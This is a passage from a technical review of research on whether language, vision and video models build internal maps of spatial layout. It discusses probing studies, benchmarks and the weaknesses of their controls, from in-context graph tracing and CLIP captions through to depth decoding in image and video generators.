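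This account does not explain why the grid becomes clear only after many words, even though previous-token heads work from the start of the prompt. Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025), in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*, offer a theory that may help. They assume that attention falls on a set of words determined by the current word, such as its neighbours, roughly in proportion to how often they have occurred. Under this and further assumptions, they prove that each word's vector approaches a fixed value, with an error of at most γ/√k at position k in the prompt, where γ is a constant. Making the prompt four times as long halves this bound. Successive layers then average the fixed values again.

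Repeated averaging preserves broad patterns better than fine ones. In the six-word example, one round keeps two-thirds of the pattern that varies smoothly around the ring but only one-third of the pattern that alternates from word to word. After a second round, four-ninths and one-ninth remain. Yang, Tanaka and Hu use this effect to explain why the grids in Llama look regular but slightly distorted, and why the grids' energy falls without reaching zero. They assume the attention pattern instead of deriving it, but they report that it accounts for more than 70% of the attention connections in real models.

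### Does changing the grid change the prediction?

In a small earlier intervention, Park and colleagues took the activation of the last word in the prompt and changed its first two principal components to match those of another word on the grid. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word in 57% of cases, compared with 17% without the change. Changing three components raised this to 68%. On the ring, the figures were 61% with two components and 77% with three, compared with 20% without the change.

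So these components affect the output. But the average activation for "apple" contains information about both the word itself and its neighbours, and the components may contain some of each. Moving an activation towards "sand" could make an induction circuit treat the current word as "sand" and retrieve the words that followed "sand" earlier, which would change the prediction in the same way even if the model had no map.

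Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, tried removing the grid from the model's activations. Ransome combined the grid directions from ten random walks, all with the same words in the same places, and deleted the three main ones. The probability on valid neighbours fell from 89.4% to 69.5%, whereas it was 89.7% after deleting three random directions. Switching off the top 32 copying heads instead lowered it to 28%, and combining this with deleting the grid directions lowered it to 20%, close to the 18.8% expected by chance. Ransome concludes that the grid is part of how the copying heads contribute to the prediction, and not just a side effect.

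But the random directions are a weak control. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, three random directions capture very little of the difference between words, while the grid directions were selected because the words differ along them. A fairer control would delete three directions that separate the words equally well but don't follow the grid. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026), another causal study of how models learn graphs from prompts, also acknowledges that its results do not rule out induction circuits.

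### Using the layout for a different question

Adjacency is part of a layout, so even a copier that stores neighbouring pairs has learned something about geometry. But it lacks any information that follows only from combining the pairs, such as which word lies two cells below another. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues tested whether models could use a layout in this way in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026).

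They began with a small change to the original task, using three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2-13B. All four models reliably named a valid next word when the walk was at the start of their own reply and they only had to continue it. The models struggled when the walk was in the user's message and they had to answer in a separate reply, although their activations matched the layout about equally well in both versions. One would expect this pattern from simple copying, which depends on the current token, because in the separate reply that token is part of the formatting between the two messages instead of the last word of the walk.

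In the main task, the model saw a random walk and then examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the word two cells below it. It then had to apply the rule to a new word. On the 4-by-4 grid, the open models got about 40% right, both for this rule and for a rule that moved one cell down. Neither score is far above the 33% that guessing could achieve. For the one-cell rule, a model could guess by naming any neighbour of the new word seen in the walk. For the two-cell rule, the six examples and the new word use up 13 of the 16 words, so a model could guess among the remaining three.

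When Lepori and colleagues wrote out each word's coordinates in the prompt, some models scored above 75%, so the rule was not the models' main difficulty. Without coordinates, the words' activations matched the grid less well in the examples than during the walk. Lepori and colleagues call such representations "inert", meaning they can be decoded but play no part in the answer.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. The two Gemini models tested were almost perfect when given explicit coordinates. They often mentioned a grid of the right size when asked to describe the structure behind a random walk, although this doesn't require knowing where each word belongs. Both companies have released stronger models since these 2025 ones, so the result doesn't establish a limit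 on language models in general.

### Predicting a step that the prompt never contained

In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) prompted Gemma-2-27B with words from a walk on a 4-by-4 grid in which each node stood for four words. Whenever the walk reached a node, the prompt showed one of its four words at random. They left out all transitions between certain words at neighbouring nodes, then tested the model on those transitions. Copying exact pairs cannot explain what they found, because the tested pairs never appeared in the prompt.

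After a long prompt, the model still scored words at neighbouring nodes higher than words elsewhere when it had not seen the transition, though by a smaller margin than for transitions it had seen. It had therefore generalised from some pairs of words to others.

The model may not have needed a map to do so. The four words at each node had similar meanings, for example all animals or all foods. If "dog" has often preceded "bread", a copying circuit that treats "dog" and "cat" as similar could also predict "bread" after "cat". This reintroduces the prior associations that random placement was supposed to remove. Four unrelated words per node would make a cleaner test. Copying circuits can also use more than the preceding word. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a head that passes on information about longer chains of earlier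 tokens, which could help an induction head choose the right context.

Hosseini and colleagues also examined how the prompt's structure affects the path activations take from one token to the next. If x_k is the activation at token k, the step to the next token is v_k = x_{k+1} − x_k, and the angle between v_k and v_{k+1} measures how sharply the path turns. On a 6-by-6 grid with one word per node, the path in the middle layers became straighter as the prompt grew from 64 to 1,024 tokens. Straightness correlated at 0.99 with the scores of valid neighbours, but this correlation is based on only five prompt lengths.

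Prompts made of separate questions and answers gave a different result. In a list of countries and their capitals, the path through the repeated formatting between question and answer straightened with more examples, but the path through the answers didn't change reliably. A straighter path therefore isn't a general sign that a model has learned the structure of a prompt. Hosseini and colleagues also didn't intervene on the path, so the correlation on the grid doesn't show that straightening improves the predictions.

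### Training on 5,075 numbered cities

In graph tracing, the model's weights stay fixed and the layout lasts only as long as the prompt. A network can also learn a layout during training, as with a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) trained on walks through Manhattan. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained small transformers from scratch on questions about 5,075 real cities, identified only by codes such as "c_0865". One task was to give the distance between two cities, as in "dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769". The six other tasks included angles, compass directions, triangle areas and whether two line segments cross. The networks never received coordinates or any text about the cities.

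Coordinates became linearly decodable for most tasks, but the arrangement of activations depended on the task. Training on distances produced thread-like shapes, training on angles produced a curved sheet, and training on compass directions produced separate clusters. Park compared networks using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is 1 if two networks arrange the same cities identically apart from rotation and scale, and close to 0 if their arrangements are unrelated. Networks trained on two or three tasks had more similar arrangements than networks trained on one, even when they shared no task, with average CKA levelling off at about 0.85 in the later layers. In a network trained on all seven tasks, the first principal components showed a recognisable world map without a probe.

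Park then tested whether new places could be added to this map. Park invented 100 cities in the Atlantic, called Atlantis, and trained the seven-task network further on questions that included them. If the network stores one location per city and uses it for every task, it should be able to learn an Atlantis city's location through one task and use it in the other six. Training on angles improved performance on Atlantis across all the tasks, but training on distances helped only with distances.

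The distance task also interfered with other tasks. Park trained the network on Atlantis with each of the 21 possible pairs of tasks and expected each pair to do at least as well as the better of its two tasks alone. Pairs that included distance often did worse than that. After training on those that included distance, a probe fitted to 4,000 of the original cities located Atlantis with errors nearly ten times as large as after training on pairs without it.

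On a flat map, the distances from a new city to three known cities that are not in a line fix its position exactly, so a lack of information is unlikely to be the cause. A network trained with Atlantis from the start placed it as accurately as any other city, so its mid-ocean location is not the cause either.

Park instead suggests that the problem lies in how further training changes the network. Training adjusts the weights to improve the answers to the training questions, which doesn't require giving a new city a position on the existing map. The network may more easily store whatever produces the right distances in directions that the other tasks don't use, which would leave the new city off the map those tasks share. When Park trained networks on one task at a time, the arrangement for distance differed most from the others, which fits this explanation. Park presents it as a hypothesis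 because the evidence is correlational and the experiments did not reveal the mechanism.

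## Does a representation follow the spatial relation or the wording that states it?

The text in graph tracing and in Park's questions about numbered cities never described the layout directly, but ordinary descriptions do so with words such as "on" and "beneath". A network can then answer many spatial questions by tracking the relation word, without working out which object is where. Sensitivity and invariance tests can help to distinguish tracking the word from working out the layout, and researchers can run these tests on a model's answers as well as its activations.

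### Changing "on" to "beneath"

In *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, Garg and Shani (2026) ran a sensitivity test on image captions. They mainly studied CLIP, OpenAI's 2021 model for matching images with captions. CLIP's text encoder summarises a caption in one vector, the activation at the end-of-text token. The closer this vector is to an image's vector, the better the match.

The captions came from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs with labelled objects and relations. Most captions had five sentences such as "A cup is on a table". Garg and Shani's test set, CASP-VL, contains 1,491 pairs of captions that differ in one spatial relation, such as "on" changed to "beneath". Another 2,400 pairs differ in the colour of one object.

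Garg and Shani trained a linear probe to name the relation, using only original captions. They then applied it to changed captions from other images and computed a score they call EICS, for Evaluation-Invariant Concept Stability:

EICS = Pr[f(h(x̃)) = ỹ] − 1/|C|

Here x̃ is the changed caption, h(x̃) its activation, f the probe, ỹ the new relation and |C| the number of relations to choose from. With 16 relations, guessing scores 0 and a perfect probe scores 1 − 1/16, or 0.938. The baseline is the same kind of probe trained on a bag of words, which records how often each word occurs in the caption but not the word order.

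| Input to the probe | EICS for colour | EICS for spatial relation |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, end of the caption | 0.312 | 0.070 |
| CLIP, average over all tokens | 0.309 | 0.093 |
| CLIP, tokens of the changed word only | 0.917 | 0.930 |
| Bag of words | 0.332 | 0.372 |
| Highest possible score | 0.917 | 0.938 |

A score of 0.070 means the probe predicted the new relation for about 13% of the changed captions, compared with 43% for the bag of words. In one split of the data, the probe predicted the relation correctly for 50 of the original captions. After those captions were changed, it still predicted the old relation for 35 and switched to the new one for only 4.

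The 0.930 at the relation word's own tokens shows that CLIP's encoder registers the word, but it isn't evidence of a layout. An activation at "beneath" can identify that word without any information about which object is beneath which. As the cup-and-plate sentences illustrated, a high EICS could come from the wording alone, and for the bag of words it does. A low score is more informative, because it means the caption vector doesn't reliably follow either the spatial relation or the wording.

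Some of the loss comes from the length of the captions. The probe has to identify one relation, but the caption contains up to five, and nothing marks which one is the target. This probably also explains why the bag of words scores so far below the maximum. When Garg and Shani kept only the changed sentence, the bag of words reached 0.938 and CLIP 0.487. For colour, the two were almost equal, at 0.784 and 0.765. So even for a single short sentence, CLIP's summary loses about half of the information about the relation that the words contain.

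These results concern summaries of text in fairly old models. SigLIP, a similar model from 2023, scored 0.038. LLaVA-1.5, which generates text about images, scored 0.115, but the token that Garg and Shani probed also had little information about colour. Garg and Shani changed only the captions, whereas tests with minimal pairs of images change the scene itself.

### How far a vector moves and where it goes

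CLIP's caption vector barely moves when the relation changes. Garg and Shani measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction. The average was 0.992 for relation changes and 0.943 for colour changes. But a small movement can carry all the information about a relation. Suppose every caption vector has a shared part of length 1 and, at right angles to it, a part that is +0.063 for "on" and −0.063 for "beneath". The cosine similarity between the two is then

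(1 − 0.063²) / (1 + 0.063²) ≈ 0.992

and a probe that reads the second part is right every time.

A larger movement is also not necessarily towards the new relation. SigLIP's vectors moved twice as far as CLIP's when the relation changed (0.016 against 0.008, measured as 1 minus the cosine similarity), yet its EICS was no higher. A vector might move because the new word is rarer, or because it makes the sentence odd. EICS takes direction into account because the probe has learned from the original captions which activations go with "beneath", and a caption changed to "beneath" counts as a success only if its activation is one of those.

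The match between captions and images also seems to depend on wording. For a sample of up to 250 relation changes, Garg and Shani compared the original and altered captions with the photograph. The accurate original caption matched better in only 34% of cases. If CLIP ignored the relation word, the figure should be about half. A result this far below half suggests that some of the new relation words improve the match whatever the picture shows.

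### Exchanging the two objects

"Cat on mat" and "mat on cat" describe opposite layouts but contain the same words, so their bag-of-words representations are identical. Garg and Shani made 1,280 one-sentence captions, swapped the two objects in each, and trained a probe to distinguish original captions from swapped ones. On new captions, the probe's accuracy was 0.574, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.535 to 0.610. Leaving out symmetric relations such as "near" lowered accuracy to 0.554.

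They call 0.574 an upper bound on how well CLIP encodes the order, because the original caption usually describes the more plausible arrangement and the probe may detect plausibility instead. But the test can also underestimate CLIP. The layout described in "the dog is left of the chair" doesn't show whether the sentence is an original caption. Even if an encoder recorded perfectly which object is where, the probe could do better than guessing only where one noun usually comes first, as "cup" does with "table". A more direct test would train the probe to predict which of the two objects is higher or further left.

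Garg and Shani's results on SugarCrepe, an existing benchmark, are better evidence that the order is weakly encoded. SugarCrepe has a model choose between a correct caption and one with the objects swapped, and the image determines which is right. CLIP and SigLIP chose correctly 60 to 62% of the time, compared with 99% for people.

### Sorting the contents of a kitchen

An invariance test changes the description of a layout without changing the layout itself. *Evaluating Language Models as Spatial Priors for Object-Goal Navigation* (Miura, 2026) included such tests in a study of whether language models could tell a robot where objects are likely to be in a room. Miura described each of a set of real rooms in structured text, listing every object's type, centre coordinates, size and the wall it touches. Miura then compared the probabilities that two openly available models, Qwen3.5-27B and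 Gemma-4-31B, assigned to this text and to altered copies.

The table gives Qwen's results for 2,848 kitchens from Finnish floor plans. The differences are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms of probability, so a difference of 6.47 nats means the real version is about 650 times as probable.

| Altered copy | Real version more probable | Mean difference (real minus altered) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixtures moved off their walls | 94.5% | 6.47 nats |
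| One fixture moved 10 cm away from its wall | 89.3% | – |
| One fixture moved 10 cm along its wall | 71.2% | – |
| Wrong wall named in the text, nothing moved | 86.6% | – |
| List sorted alphabetically, nothing moved | 19.1% | −9.09 nats |

Qwen assigned the sorted list a higher probability in four out of five kitchens. Sorting changed Qwen's probabilities more than moving the fixtures did, but for Gemma, sorting had a smaller effect than moving the fixtures (9.61 nats versus 15.54). In bathrooms, neither model clearly favoured the sorted list.

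The choice of numbers also affects how probable a layout is. Qwen assigned the kitchens it generated a log-probability 86.1 nats higher than real ones. All of Qwen's coordinates were multiples of 5 centimetres, compared with only 29% of the real ones. When Miura rounded both sets to multiples of 25 centimetres, the difference fell to 7.1 nats. Rounding also moves the objects slightly, so it changes more than the surface text, but most of the original difference evidently came from Qwen's rounder numbers. For Gemma, the difference fell from 252.8 to 113.8 nats.

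A language model predicts text, and some ways of ordering a list are more common than others, so even a model with a perfect map of the kitchen should assign some orders a higher probability. The models may therefore have a representation of the room despite the failure of invariance, which shows that the total probability of a description is a poor measure of spatial knowledge.

Miura's best test of geometry keeps the change in the text nearly constant. It moves a fixture 10 centimetres either along its wall or away from it. Both moves change one pair of coordinates, but only the second breaks contact with the wall. Qwen and Gemma gave the real kitchen a higher probability than the altered one more often when the fixture had moved away from the wall than when it had moved along it, by 18.1 and 18.8 percentage points respectively. So the probabilities respond to geometry, at least in kitchens.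 In bathrooms, the results for the two moves did not clearly differ at this distance.

In another experiment, the models had to furnish real bedrooms after Miura had told them where one object stood. Miura then moved that object to another wall and measured how far a second object followed:

κ = Σ Δt · Δa / Σ Δa · Δa

where Δa is the displacement of the given object and Δt that of the generated one. If the second object moves by the same amount, κ is 1, and if it stays put, κ is 0. Chairs followed desks with a κ of 0.69 for Qwen and 0.82 for Gemma. When the given object was a bed, chairs moved the other way, at −0.41 and −0.54, so the models weren't just copying nearby coordinates.

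The probabilities that the models assigned to layouts showed almost none of this sensitivity to the spatial relation. Miura moved objects in existing layouts by the same distance, leaving them either beside their usual partner or beside something else. For fixtures, the models assigned the real layout a higher probability than the altered one only about one percentage point more often when the object ended up beside something else. For movable furniture, there was no detectable difference. The same models can therefore look sensitive or insensitive to a spatial relation depending on which output the researcher measures.

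### The same maze as a list and as a drawing

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, gave language models each maze in two text formats. An adjacency list states every open connection, such as "(0,0) <--> (0,1)". A grid draws the maze with characters, using "#" for walls and "." for open cells. In both cases, the model had to write the route as a list of coordinates. These are the scores on 50 mazes of 5 by 5 cells, with a plain request and with an instruction to reason step by step first:

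| Model | List, plain | Grid, plain | List, step by step | Grid, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 8% | 34% | 86% | 34% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 0% | 0% | 78% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 14% | 16% | 74% | 30% |
| GPT-5-mini | 32% | 32% | 30% | 32% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the models rely on format-specific methods instead of a general map. Gemini's results also depend on the prompt. It did better with the grid, but not when it was told to reason step by step. GPT-5-mini showed no real difference between the formats.

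The grid is also a harder input for reasons that have little to do with maps. A model has to count characters to find the coordinates that the answer requires, whereas the adjacency list already contains them. With step-by-step reasoning, all four models scored between 26% and 34% on the grid, and between 8% and 16% on 7-by-7 mazes. The models come from different companies, so their scores may be similar because of the grid task itself, such as how the mazes are drawn or how answers are scored. Li and colleagues accepted only answers identical to a reference path, although their mazes contain loops and can have more than one valid route.

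In another part of the study, the models answered four true-or-false questions about distances in a maze in one prompt, and the fourth question repeated the first exactly. A model that uses one stable map should give the same answer both times. On 5-by-5 mazes, DeepSeek-Chat answered 50% correctly the first time and 84% the second, so it must have changed its answer for at least a third of the mazes. On 9-by-9 mazes, GPT-5-mini fell from 70% to 42%. This comparison avoids the problem of unequal formats, though the questions in between may have affected the second answer. The four models date from 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what newer models can do.

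### Metres and kilometres

A representation of distance should also treat "1,000 metres" and "1 kilometre" alike, although they share neither the number nor the unit. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, examined how two language models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, represent 14 distances from 1 metre to 1,000 kilometres, along with plain numbers and durations. In all 16 of the later layers tested, the gaps between activations matched gaps in the logarithm of distance better than gaps in distance itself. On a logarithmic scale, 1 and 10 metres are as far apart as 1 and 10 kilometres.

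The distances were given in mixed units, however, so the name of the unit is a surface cue to size. Suppose the distances are 1, 10 and 100 metres and 1, 10 and 100 kilometres, and the activations encode only the unit, so that the gap between two activations is zero when the units match and constant when they differ. Across the 15 possible pairs, these gaps have a rank correlation of 0.68 with the differences in log distance, but only 0.38 with the differences in distance itself. Activations that only distinguish metres from kilometres would therefore also appear to represent distance logarithmically.

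Cacioli's rank correlations with the logarithmic pattern ranged from 0.68 to 0.96 across numbers, durations and distances. A unit label would not explain the result for plain numbers, which have no units, but it could contribute to the result for distances. Both models performed at chance when they had to compare two distances, so whatever their activations contain did little to help them answer correctly.

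### The same house in several languages

Translating a description of a scene changes nearly every word but keeps the spatial layout. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (Pan, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses translation this way in MentalMap, a benchmark based on 100 simulated houses. Earlier text benchmarks of spatial reasoning, such as SpatialText, were mostly in English. MentalMap describes each scene in eight languages and in a structured format without full sentences. Native speakers checked the translations. The tasks range from retrieving a stated fact to working out directions from another viewpoint and listing what is where after a series of changes.

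Languages differed most strikingly on a yes-or-no question about the effect of a rotation, which Qwen2.5-7B got right 90% of the time in English and 0 to 3% of the time in most other languages. Pan and colleagues attribute the English score to a pattern specific to English. A score of 0% is also odd, since guessing should get about half right.

Qwen's drop from 90% to almost 0% could be the result of giving the same reply to every rotation question. SmolLM2-1.7B, the smallest model tested, scored 0% on the viewpoint tasks in English and exactly 20% in Arabic and Thai. The viewpoint score averages five tasks, so a model that got every rotation question right and everything else wrong would score 20%. That could happen if all the rotation questions have the same correct answer and the model always gives it. In that case, Qwen's score would depend on which reply it favours in each language and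 would not measure its ability to handle rotation.

Other gaps between languages are hard to attribute specifically to spatial reasoning. On questions that only require finding a stated fact, nine models averaged 50% in English, Spanish and German but 29% in Arabic. Much of the Arabic deficit on harder tasks may therefore come from difficulty reading the description. But better wording isn't enough for the viewpoint tasks, where GPT-4o scored 32% in English and 34% with the structured format.

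Pan and colleagues also gave a sample of the questions to at least three native speakers of each language, who could not take notes. The speakers scored 0% on the viewpoint questions in all eight languages, so failing these questions is not evidence that someone lacks a sense of space.

MentalMap tests only the models' answers. An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, looked at activations in English, Chinese and Arabic. One of their tasks states relations such as "A is left of B" and "B is above C" and asks where the last object lies relative to the first. Another gives a series of movements and asks for the final position, and a third gives a series of turns and asks for the final direction. These were the best R² values for linear probes on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

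| Quantity | English | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative position | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Final coordinates | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Direction after turns | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

An and colleagues then used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Only 12 to 18% of the features overlapped between the three kinds of task. The features that contributed most to the predictions also overlapped little between languages, even where the probes did about equally well. They conclude that the models have partial, task-dependent spatial representations rather than a single general map. The numbers need some caution because the paper's text gives an R² of about 0.25 for final coordinates in English while its table gives 0.40, and the table lists layer 31 as the best layer of the base version of Qwen2.5-7B,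 which has only 28 layers.

A probe could read spatial information from Llama-3-8B that the model's answers did not reflect. In English, relative positions were slightly more decodable from Llama than from Qwen, with an R² of 0.38 for Llama, but Llama answered only 4% of the questions correctly, against 49% for Qwen. Guessing would have given about 25%, so Llama probably often failed to reply in the required format. There is some evidence that spatial information affects Qwen's answers. In the movement task, replacing Qwen's middle-layer activations with those for a different position shifted its answers towards that position.

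The result for relative position may not require a layout at all. Each description contains between 3 and 10 statements, and each statement places a new object one step from an earlier one. The true displacement between the first and last objects is the sum of the steps on the chain that links them. Someone who ignored the objects entirely could instead count the direction words in the whole text, for instance subtracting the number of "right"s from the number of "left"s. This count includes every step on the chain, plus irrelevant steps to other objects. If the text generator picks every direction and every permitted earlier object with equal probability, the best linear prediction from such counts has

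R² = (average steps on the chain) / (average steps in the text) ≈ 2.76 / 6.5 ≈ 0.42

The highest R² that An and colleagues found for relative position, in any model or language, was 0.38.

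## How much three-dimensional structure can be decoded from vision models?

Photographs have their own surface cues, just as text has direction words. Things low in the frame are usually near, floors face upwards, and people tend to photograph chairs from a few standard angles. A vision model could learn these regularities without recovering the layout of any particular scene.

El Banani, Raj and colleagues (2024), in *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models*, proposed two criteria for telling whether a model represents a scene in three dimensions. First, its activations for a single image should encode how far away each visible point is and which way the surface faces there. Second, the same physical point should get similar activations from different viewpoints. The second criterion tests invariance, because moving the camera changes almost every pixel but not the scene.

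### Measuring depth, orientation and agreement

For the first criterion, El Banani and colleagues froze each model and trained a small neural network to predict the depth of every pixel from activations in several layers. The main score is the share of pixels for which the predicted depth d̂ and the true depth d satisfy

max(d̂/d, d/d̂) < 1.25

For a wall 4 metres away, any prediction between 3.2 and 5 metres counts as correct. A similar probe predicts the surface normal, the direction at right angles to the surface. Its error is the angle between the predicted and true directions.

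El Banani and colleagues used nonlinear probes because they saw no reason why a model should store depth linearly. These probes can compute more of the answer themselves than the probes for place names could, so differences between models are more informative than any single score. El Banani and colleagues also avoided fine-tuning (training the model itself further), since success might then only show that the model's weights were a good starting point for learning about depth.

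The second criterion needs no probe. For a point p in one image, the researchers find the two points in the other image with the most similar activations, q₀ and q₁. They then compute

r = 1 − D(p, q₀) / D(p, q₁)

where D is 1 minus the cosine similarity. If the best match is much closer than the runner-up, r is near 1, and if the two are about equally close, it is near 0. The score is the share of the 1,000 matches with the highest r that land within a set distance of the correct point.

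### Good depth, poor matching

The table shows four of the models. The depth and orientation scores are for indoor scenes, and the matching scores are for pairs of photographs of the same object, using each model's best layer on average.

| Model | Training task | Depth within 25% | Normal within 11.25° | Matches, views 0–30° apart | Matches, views 90–120° apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | give related views of an image similar activations | 93% | 62% | 91% | 32% |
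| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | generate images from text | 83% | 58% | 91% | 11% |
| MAE | fill in hidden parts of images | 68% | 45% | 77% | 11% |
| CLIP | match images with captions | 52% | 29% | 42% | 11% |

DINOv2 and Stable Diffusion did well on the first criterion, with depth maps that showed details such as chair legs. El Banani and colleagues think that CLIP and MAE mostly capture rough rules such as "floor pixels are close". If so, a score of 52% may require little more than information about where things usually appear in a photograph. Such rules help less with single objects, which appear in more varied poses, and CLIP's score for surface normals fell from 29% to 17%, while DINOv2's fell from 62% to 48%.

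Learning from captions alone doesn't explain CLIP's poor result, because a convolutional version scored 78% on depth, compared with 52% for a transformer trained on the same data. DINOv2's score needs some caution because its developers chose its training images using several existing datasets, including the one that supplied these indoor scenes.

Models became much worse at matching points between two views as the difference in viewpoint grew. Some decline is inevitable because views from very different angles share less visible surface, but the size of the decline also depended on the model. DINOv2 and Stable Diffusion started at the same level, yet at the widest angles DINOv2 still matched a third of the points, while Stable Diffusion matched fewer.

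As with the rats in the rectangular box, the mistakes suggest which cues were used. When the viewing angle changed a lot, Stable Diffusion still matched chair legs with chair legs, but often chose the wrong leg. It seemed to combine the type of part with its position in the picture, as in "the chair leg on the right", which is a different leg when the chair is seen from behind. On aeroplanes, it confused the left and right stabilisers but still found the vertical one. El Banani and colleagues concluded that the models' representations are "view-consistent, not 3D consistent".

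Newer image generators do very well on the first criterion after some further training. In *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners*, Gabeur, Long and colleagues (2026) trained Google's Nano Banana Pro on a small amount of data for vision tasks. The resulting model estimated 92.9% of depths to within 25% of the true value, averaged over four datasets, compared with 91.8% for the specialist model Depth Anything 3. They consider this strong evidence that the original generator already had the necessary representations. A probe of frozen activations would be stronger evidence, because the extra training included depth and surface normals.

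### Reading a whole scene from video

Separate depth maps for two frames don't show how the frames fit together. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?*, therefore tested whether a probe could recover one layout for a whole clip. From a frozen model's activations for four frames, the probe predicts three things:

- a point map, which gives the 3D coordinates of every visible pixel relative to the camera in the first frame
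- a depth map for each frame
- the camera's pose (its position and orientation) in each frame, relative to the first.

The probe is a small transformer that alternates between combining information within each frame and across frames. Most of the video models tested were diffusion models, which generate videos by removing noise step by step. For these, Huang and colleagues added noise to a real clip, ran one denoising step and recorded the model's activations.

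The point error is the average distance between predicted and reference points after rescaling and aligning the two sets. For camera pose, let e be the larger of two errors, one in the camera's rotation and one in its direction of movement. The score averages the share of frame pairs with an error of at most θ over all thresholds up to 30 degrees:

AUC@30 = (1/30) ∫₀³⁰ Pr(e ≤ θ) dθ

If e were exactly 10 degrees for every pair, the score would be 20/30, or 0.67. Of the datasets in the table, CO3Dv2 contains videos in which the camera circles a single object, and DL3DV contains large, cluttered scenes. Point errors in the table are multiplied by 10.

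| Model | CO3Dv2 point error | CO3Dv2 pose score | DL3DV point error | DL3DV depth error | DL3DV pose score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, one frame at a time | 0.559 | 0.508 | 2.814 | 0.534 | 0.245 |
| V-JEPA (video, not a generator) | 0.439 | 0.619 | 1.576 | 0.613 | 0.558 |
| CogVideoX (generator) | 0.485 | 0.569 | 1.748 | 0.608 | 0.486 |
| Aether (CogVideoX with 3D training) | 0.501 | 0.571 | 1.566 | 0.574 | 0.527 |
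| Open-Sora 2.0 (generator) | 0.391 | 0.643 | 1.306 | 0.445 | 0.607 |
| WAN2.1-14B (generator) | 0.284 | 0.736 | 1.051 | 0.323 | 0.660 |
| Fast3R (trained for 3D reconstruction) | 0.262 | 0.769 | 1.379 | 0.514 | 0.637 |

DINOv2 and Fast3R are controls. DINOv2 processes each frame separately, so the probe has to infer how the frames relate. On DL3DV, its depth error is lower than V-JEPA's, but its point error is almost 80% higher. A model can therefore do fairly well on depth without providing a common layout for several views.

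WAN, which had no 3D training, came close to Fast3R on single objects (CO3D) and beat it on every measure for large scenes (DL3DV). Fast3R may have led only on CO3D because its training data included CO3D but not DL3DV. A probe half as wide gave larger errors but the same ranking of models.

Neither size nor 3D training helped consistently. The 14-billion-parameter WAN had a point error 23% lower than the 1.3-billion version, but was also trained on additional high-quality data. The 5-billion-parameter CogVideoX did 2% worse than the 2-billion version. Aether's extra 3D training, mostly on synthetic scenes, improved its results on DL3DV but slightly raised its point and depth errors on single objects.

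The middle layers worked best in all the generators tested, with a small but not minimal amount of added noise. *Gen4U* (2026), which also decodes depth from a frozen video generator, found the best activations later, about 80% of the way through the network.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether WAN's activations help with 3D reconstruction. They trained the reconstruction network VGGT on the two datasets, once with its usual DINO features and once with frozen WAN activations. On DL3DV, using WAN's activations reduced the point error from 2.75 to 1.03. The WAN version typically needed less than a tenth of the training data to outperform the DINO version.

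These results show that video generators contain a lot of information about a scene's layout, but they may not have computed the layout itself. When a camera moves sideways, near objects cross the frame faster than distant ones, so activations that recorded only how each patch moves would help a probe work out depth and camera movement. DINOv2 lacks this information because it never compares frames. Its lower scores therefore don't show how much of the geometry the video models compute and how much the probe does.

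### Why agreement between views can mislead

Huang and colleagues also matched points across frames by finding the most similar activations, much as El Banani and colleagues had done. The video generators that matched points better also had lower errors on the 3D probe. But this relationship did not hold across types of model. DINOv2 matched points better than V-JEPA did but had a higher point error.

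They suggest two reasons. The noise added to a generator's input can give the same physical point different activations in different frames. Video models may also encode how a point is moving at each moment, which helps to recover the layout but makes the point's activations less alike across frames.

Matching can fail even when activations encode distance perfectly. Suppose a lamp is 2 metres in front of a camera, a chair is 3 metres away directly behind the lamp, and the activations encode only distance from the camera. If the camera moves to 2 metres beyond the chair and looks back, the chair is now 2 metres away and the lamp 3. Matching by activation then pairs the lamp in each view with the chair in the other. Conversely, activations that encoded only the words "lamp" and "chair" would match perfectly but contain no distances.

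Poor matching therefore shows that activations depend on the viewpoint, but not that they fail to encode a layout. The same is true of confusing a chair's legs, because a model that recorded each leg's position relative to the camera could make that mistake too. El Banani and colleagues suggest that the models may learn view-dependent representations of shape.

### A depth code inside an image generator

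In an earlier study, *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) decoded and then changed a representation inside the first version of Stable Diffusion, which turns random noise into a picture in a series of denoising steps. They generated 1,000 pictures in 15 steps each and kept 617 after removing unsuitable ones. Two other networks then estimated the depth of each pixel and marked the main object.

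Linear probes could predict both from the generator's activations. At the last step, the error for depth was 0.47 on a relative scale. For the main object, the overlap between the predicted area A and the marked area B was 0.85, measured as

Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

which is 1 for identical areas and 0 for areas with nothing in common.

Most of this information was present early. By step 5, when the picture still looked like noise to a person, the depth error was 0.53 and the overlap 0.84. For one picture of a hotel room, the network that supplied the depth labels could not recover the depth from the unfinished image until step 11.

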